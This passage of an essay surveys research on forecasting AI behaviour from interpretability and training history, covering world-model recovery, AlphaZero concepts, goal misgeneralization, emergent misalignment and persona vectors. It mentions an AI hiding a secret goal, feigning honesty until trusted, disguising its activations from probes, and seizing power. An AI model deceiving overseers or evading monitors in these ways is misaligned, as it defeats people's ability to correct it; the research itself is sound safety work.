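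Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have an accurate model of its environment, and that people can recover this model from the agent's choices.

Their method resembles offering bets. Suppose a factory machine sometimes jams. Researchers give the agent a goal it can meet by using the machine 100 times with either at most 30 jams or more than 30. The agent can't control the jams and must commit to one of these options with its first action. If it picks the first, it is acting as if the machine jams no more than about 30% of the time. Researchers can repeat this with other thresholds to see where the agent's choice switches.

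For an event whose true probability is $P$, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is the largest proportion by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. Suppose an event happens half the time and the agent falls short by at most 10%. The recovered probability could then be wrong by up to 24 percentage points with goals of 11 steps, but by only about 7 with goals of 101 steps.

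Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions and shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals. An agent therefore can't avoid having a recoverable model by randomising its choices.

These theorems are consistent with the medical example, in which observers watched an AI pursue one goal in one environment. Richens and colleagues let observers set many goals, in an environment where the agent is already competent. If doctors could set enough goals for a medical AI that already treated patients on the drug competently, they could find out how it modeled the treatments' effects.

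But to recover an agent's world model, the method requires knowing that the agent is really pursuing the goals it has been set. Richens and colleagues contrast it with older methods, which infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and world model. An AI with a secret goal could choose its answers to serve that goal, and researchers who assumed it was pursuing the goals they had set would recover a false world model.

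The theorem suggests one way a stronger mind may be easier to predict. As an agent becomes more competent, its beliefs about its environment have to get closer to the truth, so there are fewer beliefs it could have. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, its aims don't have to converge in the same way. Knowing that an AI's beliefs are close to the truth is also of limited use when the AI knows more than people do, because people can't predict its beliefs from truths they don't know.

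### What access to the internals would add

Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty in their examples to observers not knowing the mechanisms behind the AI's decisions. They show that even partial knowledge of how causes are connected in the AI's model can narrow the range of its possible behaviour. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think interpretability could improve forecasts.

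The medical example shows how little a reader might need to know. Suppose the AI believes that, among the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change, treatment 1 would help a share $a$ and treatment 0 a share $b$. It will choose treatment 1 if

$$0.4 + 0.6a > 0.2 + 0.6b$$

or in other words if $b - a$ is less than a third. In model A the difference is −2/3 and in model B it is 1. Researchers wouldn't have to decode the whole model, or even find the exact values of $a$ and $b$. They could predict the decision from a fairly rough reading of one belief, which is the kind of coarse prediction from fine detail that Erik had in mind.

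Researchers might not find the belief, however. By "world model", Bellot and colleagues mean a mathematical description that matches the AI's choices, and they make no claim about how the AI thinks. A network might contain no belief about patients on the drug until someone asks it about one. In that case, researchers would have to run the network on such a case or understand the weights well enough to work out what it would compute.

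They would also need to read the AI's goal. Someone who knew exactly what the medical AI believed about each treatment still couldn't predict its choice without knowing whether its goal was for patients to get better. In Bellot and colleagues' framework, knowing the goal and knowing the world model each reduce the uncertainty, and observers generally need some of both.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

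DeepMind's AlphaZero became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that humans didn't have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. Their study is the best direct test so far of whether people can learn to follow the reasoning of a system that outperforms them.

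AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered, and looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the rejected continuation. Such a direction might stand for something that the plan was increasing, such as control of space. They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan was avoiding. Many directions can meet these conditions, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, to find ideas that it had learned late in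 training.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both of the researchers' tests. The first test checked whether a direction captured a general idea. The researchers collected positions that fitted the direction, took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time, and trained it on some of those positions. If the idea was general, this student should improve on other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then compared the remaining directions with patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and dropped 27.1% of them because the patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe them better.

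Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
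| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which tempted Black into a pawn move that weakened the king's defence, and then withdrew it to e3. A few moves later in the continuation it had calculated, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players normally consider this a bad trade, and it would have lost the game without the weakness created by Black's pawn move.

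The researchers never told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and had trouble describing them. They admit that it isn't clear what the positions for a single concept have in common. The players seem to have learned something from the examples, though nobody could put it into words. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as an example of interpretability with a concrete, tested use.

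But the trial had only four participants and no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned partly to look for strange moves in general, and that some puzzles may have been harder than others. Even after studying the solutions, some of the strongest players alive still missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time.

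The study also fits Vinge's argument. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves by getting better at finding good moves themselves, and they did so after AlphaZero had shown them the answers. The earlier version of AlphaZero also learned from the final one. In some cases, 50 rounds of training on examples brought it to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This is encouraging for the idea of having a new system explain itself to an older one. But Schut and colleagues didn't test whether somebody who had studied only the earlier version could have said which concepts the final version would discover, which is what matters for forecasting.

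### How far a closed game carries over

Chess makes this much easier than it would be with a superintelligence. Everyone knew that AlphaZero's goal was to win, and it could not act outside the game. The researchers could safely run it as often as they liked. It also had no incentive to mislead them, so they could treat its preferred continuations as reliable evidence of which moves it rated best.

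The human experts were also close enough to AlphaZero to learn from it. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could absorb the new concepts. In a field where an AI was much further ahead, there might be no one who could learn from it.

Even predicting that the stronger player will win requires knowing which player is stronger. Someone watching two superhuman chess programs play each other can't predict the result just from knowing that both are playing to win. If several AIs with different aims were competing in the real world, a forecaster would need to know their relative strength as well as their aims.

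Knowing an agent's goal also lets people predict only the outcomes that the goal covers. Someone who was certain that AlphaZero would win the game with the bishop on g5 could not have said whether it would still have its queen, because winning doesn't require keeping it. People want to know what a superintelligence would do to them, and if its goal doesn't concern them, they can't find out just by being sure that it will succeed. They might still reason that almost any goal would lead it to treat them in a certain way, for example by taking resources they need. Otherwise they would have to predict its particular decisions, which Vinge thought impossible.

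## Whether a model's internals foretell what it does in new situations

Forecasting a successor's behavior means predicting what a different model will do in new situations. Researchers can start with an easier problem by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing only the situation. They study the model on familiar inputs, then try to predict what it will do with inputs unlike its training data. If they can't do this for a model they already have, they have little hope of doing it for one that doesn't exist yet.

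### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. The networks had the same basic design as language models but at most about 150,000 weights.

Two different rules fit the training strings. Let $o(j)$ be the number of opening brackets among the first $j$ brackets of a string, and $c(j)$ the number of closing ones. The counting rule accepts a string of length $n$ if the totals match:

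$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before one has opened for it:

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it. But the running difference between opening and closing brackets goes 1, 0, −1, 0. It drops below zero at the third bracket, so the nesting rule rejects the string.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
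|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | accept | accept | training |
| "((()" | reject | reject | training |
| "())(" | accept | reject | the final test only |

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could classify them all correctly using either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule does, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, close to the nesting rule, which rejects them all. Many of the others were in between.

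Another 18 networks used a third rule, accepting a string if its first bracket was an opening one and rejecting it otherwise. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts half of the ones that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on.

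To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. A head gives each earlier position a weight, which sets how much information it takes from there. In some heads, the weights separated the brackets at which the running difference was negative from all the others. For "())(", such a head would give the third bracket either the most weight or the least. This gives the network the information that the nesting rule needs, so the researchers guessed that a network with such a head would follow that rule.

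A head counted if it made this separation on at least 80% of the familiar strings where it was possible. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The method missed 32% of the networks that followed the rule, because they had no such head. None of the one-layer networks had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

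Li and colleagues also tested how well several methods predicted the behaviour of networks they hadn't used to develop the predictions. Each score below is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the prediction used | New networks, known training settings | New networks, new training settings |
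|---|---|---|
| Whether the network had a head of this kind | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone, such as the number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen how other networks with the same settings turned out, they predicted best without using the internals. With new settings, the training recipe was almost no help, but the internals still helped. Developers would probably train a superintelligence in new ways, so the right-hand column is more relevant to forecasting its behavior. A score of 0.73 is useful but too low to rely on heavily.

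### Signs that aren't causes

To check whether the networks used these heads, Li and colleagues disabled them by making every head weigh all earlier brackets equally. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on the new strings were large. Some heads always favoured the brackets where the running difference was negative, and networks with these heads nested less after the change. Other heads favoured those brackets only if the string also ended at a negative point. Networks with this second type unexpectedly nested more, which suggests that these heads may have been hindering nesting.

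This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, disabling either type of head tended to reduce nesting.

A second experiment used 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. The training sentences fit two rules. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attended strongly to the main auxiliary, and 76% of the networks that had one followed the correct rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 networks did, so knowing whether a network had such a head improved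 the forecast only modestly. When the researchers disabled these heads, the networks' behaviour hardly changed.

A sign can help predict something without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm, so the heads may still be useful for prediction even though that result would usually be a reason to dismiss them as unimportant. Forecasters therefore don't always need to find the mechanism that produces a behaviour. However, a sign is reliable only while it stays correlated with what it indicates. If developers changed a network's training in a way that affected these heads, the heads might disappear while the rule remained, or the other way round.

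The results also give reason to distrust causal tests done only on familiar inputs. The effects of disabling attention on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on new strings. A component that seems unimportant in ordinary use may matter a great deal in unusual situations, perhaps because the network has backups that work only on familiar inputs.

Causes did predict behavior better in a larger language model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after they altered a task in ways that shouldn't matter. One task asked whether an item's price fell between two limits. They knew where the model stored intermediate results, such as whether the price was above the lower limit. They replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign,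 copied the intermediate result from the altered question into runs on familiar questions, and checked whether the model then gave the answer that the copied result should produce. If it did, they predicted that the model had answered the altered question correctly.

On the same scale, this method scored 0.86 for the change of currency, while the model's own confidence scored 0.63. It was the best method for eight of the ten changes they tried. But it needs the model's activations while the model answers the new question, so it judges an answer the model is already giving. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) draws the same distinction between probes that read the current run and forecasts of what a model would do in others. Li and colleagues' method is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it examines the networks only on familiar strings.

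### A maze-solver with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that, unlike bracket classifiers, pursues something. Other researchers had trained it to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to that corner instead of the cheese.

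Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances, such as the distance from the decision point to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. These predictions used the layout of the maze and the network's earlier choices in such mazes, not its activations.

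They found 11 sets of activations, called channels, that tracked the cheese's location inside the network. In 200 mazes, they replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's most likely move at the point of decision 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the network to a chosen place by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. Moving the actual cheese worked better, which suggests that the network had other ways of tracking it that they hadn't found.

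These channels tracked the cheese and influenced the network's moves. Someone who found them while watching the network in its training mazes could easily have concluded that it would head for the cheese, but that would have been wrong in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. A good forecast would also have required finding what drew the network to the corner and working out which goal would win when the two conflicted.

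Later maze studies have compared many agents to look for patterns in the goals they learn. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 100 agents whose training differed only in the random seed. The paper is mainly about how one training procedure can produce equally capable agents with different goals.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on as a goal. The agents might have behaved erratically, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the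 chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The agent is equally likely to choose either of two objects with equal scores, and if one object's score is higher by 1, the agent chooses it about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. People could therefore predict an agent's choices in many new situations from its choices in others, without examining the network's internals.

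### Inferring motives instead of circuits

Brown and Young then predicted the agents' preferences from their training history alone. They assumed that each agent assigns a value to each colour and shape, and that training on a goal raises the values of its features until the agent reliably pursues it. They also allowed for some features being easier to learn than others. In these networks, shape usually mattered more than colour. Their model used 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, although each agent's network had 4.8 million weights. It worked on kinds of training they hadn't used to fit it.

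Supporters call this approach developmental cognitive interpretability. They want to explain an AI's behaviour in terms of motives, beliefs and goals, and to work out how these arise during training. A full account of the network's circuits may take too long to produce, and the approach doesn't need one. It works only if an AI's behaviour in new situations has some order, a few motives can describe that order, and researchers can learn from similar AIs which motives a given kind of training produces. Brown and Young have evidence for all three conditions in mazes, but nobody has directly shown that a language model's training history predicts its motives in this way.

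The main difficulty, which Soares raised about the model imitating Alice, is that different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model that has been honest in every test may value honesty, may have learned that honest answers get rewarded, or may be waiting until people trust it. Failure can be ambiguous too, because an agent may lack the ability to reach a goal rather than the goal itself, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

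A training history can show which motives are likely, but it can't distinguish between systems that share that history. In the bracket experiment, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training strings sometimes changed a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. If a powerful AI's motives also depend on chance, people would need evidence about that particular AI, and its internals are an obvious place to look for it.

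Researchers have begun to read goals and plans in language models. Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid described in text, and trained probes on its activations to recover its position, the goal's location and its next few moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the rough map that the probes recovered. Such a map can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal, because a move that looks wrong on the real grid may make sense if the model's internal map puts the goal somewhere else. The model also had a weakness for a useless key, which a description of its official goal would leave out. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key.

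In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found a small set of attention heads that encode a model's next sub-goal while it works on code. When they transplanted this encoding into a task in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation with different code. This suggests that the heads encode the sub-goal in a form that can apply to more than one situation. But a sub-goal such as checking whether a word is a palindrome is very different from a lasting motive.

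Inferring beliefs and motives from behaviour may get easier as AIs improve. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers used models' answers to questions about probabilities to predict the models' held-out decisions. More capable models were more coherent across settings, so the researchers needed less information about each setting to predict their decisions accurately. This is encouraging for people who hope to forecast a successor's behaviour, provided that the successor isn't giving misleading answers.

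### Interpretations that could turn out to be wrong

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an interpretation should meet the same standards as other scientific claims, which means it should be falsifiable, reproducible, and able to predict something nobody has yet observed.

In their example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron determines the gender of the translation. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model has a bias about professions, or it might detect men. Both interpretations fit every training sentence. Only new sentences, about women who are doctors or men who aren't, could show which is right. A researcher who labelled the neuron "doctor" without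 trying such sentences could badly mispredict how the model would translate them.

Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods and found that none met all three standards. They judged probes to be reproducible but only possibly predictive, and sparse autoencoders to be possibly predictive but not reproducible. Studies of attention met none of the standards. That last verdict seems too harsh, because attention patterns in the bracket experiment predicted the behaviour of held-out networks. Rating specific claims would be fairer than rating whole families of methods, since some readings of attention patterns are precise enough to test while others are too vague to predict anything.

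*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test for the explanations models give of their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and tries to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should improve the observer's predictions. Researchers could apply the same test to a reading of a model's activations.

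### Predictions about language models

One of the best examples of such a prediction comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Certain attention heads attend to the previous line break and help the model count the characters since then. The researchers noticed that in records of changes to computer code, the same heads also attended to "@@", which marks the start of a section. They reasoned that "@@" in ordinary prose might disrupt the count.

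Inserting "@@" did divert the heads' attention, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most did only moderate harm, and the line break usually remained the model's top prediction. The few pairs that did serious harm mostly came from code. Studying the mechanism led the researchers to a weakness that ordinary testing could easily have missed, since testers would have been unlikely to try "@@" in the middle of a sentence about aluminium.

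Other researchers in 2026 wrote down their predictions in advance, which makes a failure harder to explain away. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, patterns of activations that make a model perform a particular task. Before testing six models, the researchers predicted a range for the average score on each of 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. All 12 scores were above their predicted ranges, six of them far above. The researchers expected capitalising a word to hardly work and predicted a score of at most 0.05, but the score was 0.47. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, fixed six predictions and a pass mark for each before the researchers looked at the test data, and reported the predictions that failed.

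Predicting a model's choices from its activations can work barely better than guessing. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested a probe that scored 0.030 on development data, where guessing would have scored about 0.028. A comparison method that used the text and the model's choice scored 0.156. Without such comparisons, even a higher score from the probe could have been misleading.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition that tests something close to the forecasting problem on strong reasoning models. Entrants get an olympiad-level maths problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will still be right when the problem changes, for example when the side lengths of a triangle are changed. The organisers keep 30 problems private for the final test. In their first trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe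 was right 58% of the time and a method based on signs of the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results varied considerably between parts of the data. These simple methods predicted only weakly, even with a fairly small model and a yes-or-no question.

### What a success would show about a successor

If methods like these became reliable, they would help most with a successor that has the same weights and more time to think. With any other successor, people would need a separate reason to believe that it still had the mechanisms their forecasts relied on.

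They would also need to know how far to trust the forecasts. Li and colleagues can give a figure of 96% for theirs because they checked what 180 networks did. Nobody will have that many superintelligences to check. People could measure a method's accuracy on weaker systems, but they would be assuming that the same internal signs mean the same thing in stronger ones. That isn't a safe assumption even within one network. A quarter of the heads that had favoured negative points only in strings ending at a negative point favoured them consistently on the new strings, none of which ended at a negative point.

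The experiments were also easier because there were few possible rules to consider. Li and colleagues built their training data around two rules, and still found 18 networks that used a third. Nobody could list all the rules that fit a superintelligence's behaviour so far, and the one that matters might have no visible effect until circumstances change.

Reading a fledgling AI's internals could still help people choose what to test. Gurnee and colleagues could check their account of the line-counting heads by inserting "@@" and seeing what happened. Similarly, people could look in a fledgling's internals for unusual situations in which it might behave badly, then put it in those situations while it was still weak enough to correct. This wouldn't work for situations they can't safely create, such as one in which the AI really could seize power.

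## Whether what is true of a young AI stays true as it grows

Even a perfect account of a fledgling AI describes only the system researchers studied. Its developers would probably train it further and build larger models along the same lines before reaching superintelligence, and the AI might eventually examine its own goals and change some of them. Researchers have run many experiments on further training and a fair number on model size, but they mostly have only arguments about how an AI might revise its own goals.

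### Small amounts of training with large effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. The effect mostly disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that their model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

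Someone who had studied GPT-4o beforehand and read the new training data would probably have predicted worse code and not much else. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why the effect spread so widely. They produced the same misalignment by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then compared its activations before and after training. From the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder, they picked out 1,000 that had become more active. They then strengthened each of these in the original model to see which ones made it misbehave.

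One of the most effective features, which they called the "toxic persona", usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Some of these characters would give bad medical advice, so training on such advice strengthens those characters as a whole, including what they say about other subjects.

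The feature was already much more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared only when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad, so developers watching the feature could have stopped training before the model's behaviour changed.

But they would have had to know which feature to watch, and the OpenAI researchers found it by studying models that were already misaligned. The training was also short, so the model's internals stayed similar enough for one autoencoder to work before and after. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues expect that longer training might require other tools. The misalignment was unusually easy to remove. Thirty-five steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, almost eliminated it.

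Other searches for similar signs have had mixed results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models misaligned by different bad examples, and three of the five attention heads it ranks highest are in the same places in all of them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a study of four models, most of the features that changed most had no obvious connection with alignment. Many concerned things like the structure of a conversation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but the effect depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. An apparent quick cure depended largely on the length of the responses, and the evidence for stable internal signs was limited.

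### Characters that form early

Anthropic researchers, including Lindsey, introduced a simpler way to find such characters in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how it works. Researchers prompt a model to answer questions in, say, an evil way and then in a harmless way. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract:

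$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result $v$ is a persona vector. Adding it to the model's activations should make the model behave more like the evil character, and developers can track it during training to see whether the model is drifting toward that character.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four of these vectors through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers published copies saved at many stages. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. These early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model, even though they were at an angle of roughly 70 degrees to the vectors extracted at the end of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while the one for humour barely worked even by the end. A second model, Apertus-8B,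 showed broadly the same pattern.

So some findings about a model survive nearly all of its training. But the finding that survived is that the model can represent an evil character, which well-behaved models can do too. How readily OLMo expressed that character changed in the later stages, especially when its developers trained it on preferences between pairs of answers. Forecasters need to know which character a successor will adopt, and that depends on training it hasn't had yet.

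### Predicting the effect of training in advance

Developers might still be able to predict what new training will do by examining the model before they start. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained four models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on 49 of those values one at a time, using two training methods. Then they gave each model dilemmas in which two values conflicted, to see how training on one value affected the model's support for the others.

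Let $a$ be the rate at which a model supported some other value before the training, and $a'$ the rate afterwards. They scored the change as

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If support rises from 60% to 80%, $G$ is 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to 100%. If it falls from 60% to 30%, $G$ is −0.5.

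To predict these scores, they made a vector for each value and assumed that training on one value would help another more if their vectors pointed in similar directions. A correlation of 1 would mean the method ranked all the effects correctly. The best methods that used activations reached 0.45, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached 0.05. No method that compares values by similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, but training on one value can help a second more than training on the second helps the first.

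The difference between 0.45 and 0.05 is good evidence that a model's internals contain information about its future character that the names of its values don't. Still, 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so developers could use it to decide which side effects to test for first, but not to rule any out.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict changes that people couldn't find by reading the training data at all. Their data looked harmless, and both keyword searches and GPT-4o failed to find anything suspicious in it, but training on it changed which animals, places or leaders a model called its favourite. They ran the data through the untrained model, averaged its activations to get $h_f$, and added this average while the model answered a test question:

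$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h_f$$

Here $a$ stands for the model's normal activations and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to add the average. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

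The predictions for the panda and the United Kingdom were close. The method predicted a modest rise for Reagan, but he became the model's answer nearly every time. It also predicted a rise for New York, but the model almost stopped naming the city. The researchers chose the best result from a range of values of $\alpha$, which probably makes the method look better than it would in a real forecast.

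Nadaf looked for the characters behind emergent misalignment before any bad training. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations over them had to come from the model's idea of who was speaking. For four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely in the same few directions. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout a round of bad training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have worked partly by blocking learning from that data.

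Nadaf's forecasts were less impressive. The first step of training on insecure code predicted fairly well how far the model's probabilities would shift towards misaligned answers on each group of questions over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But it mostly predicted how easily any training would shift the probabilities for that group. When the models wrote their own answers, those trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the harmless version.

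Goodfire would rather follow a model's training step by step than forecast where it will end. Its paper *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on text that does basic maths in the style of a pirate. Interpretability tools separate the resulting change into parts, such as better maths and more pirate talk, and developers could then choose to keep only the maths. Goodfire also reports that a probe for hallucinations still worked on a model after long training that used the probe's scores as a reward. During that training the probe read a frozen copy of the model, so the model couldn't learn to disguise its own activations. But Goodfire acknowledges that the meanings of a model's components drift during training, and says that keeping its tools up to date is perhaps its hardest problem.

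### From smaller models to larger ones

A larger model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the old model's directions. Researchers can try to translate them, though. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through a small model A and a larger model B from the same family, then looked for a simple rule that would convert one set of activations into the other:

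$$h_B \approx P h_A + b$$

The table of numbers $P$ and the list $b$ are the same for all text. A fixed rule like this probably wouldn't work if the two models represented the world in completely different ways.

The translation worked fairly well. Probes from one small model could usually detect the same concepts in another about twice its size without retraining. Directions that made a 2-billion-weight model answer in a particular language had the same effect on a 9-billion-weight model for some languages, but worked poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) also found that directions from small models could keep their effects in large ones after a similar translation.

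Chen and colleagues also built hybrids that joined the early layers of the small model to the later layers of the large one. With two versions of GPT-2, the hybrid's prediction error was 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07 and well above the large model's 2.77. A hybrid of two of Google's Gemma 2 models did worse than either model alone.

Translating features from a smaller model to a larger one is likely to miss some of the larger model's features, for a geometrical reason. The smaller GPT-2 uses lists of 768 numbers, and the larger one uses lists of 1,024. Everything translated from the smaller model therefore has to fit in a 768-dimensional slice of the larger model's space, and researchers can't find anything outside that slice by translation. If a successor's new ideas lay outside it, a dictionary translated from the fledgling would not include them.

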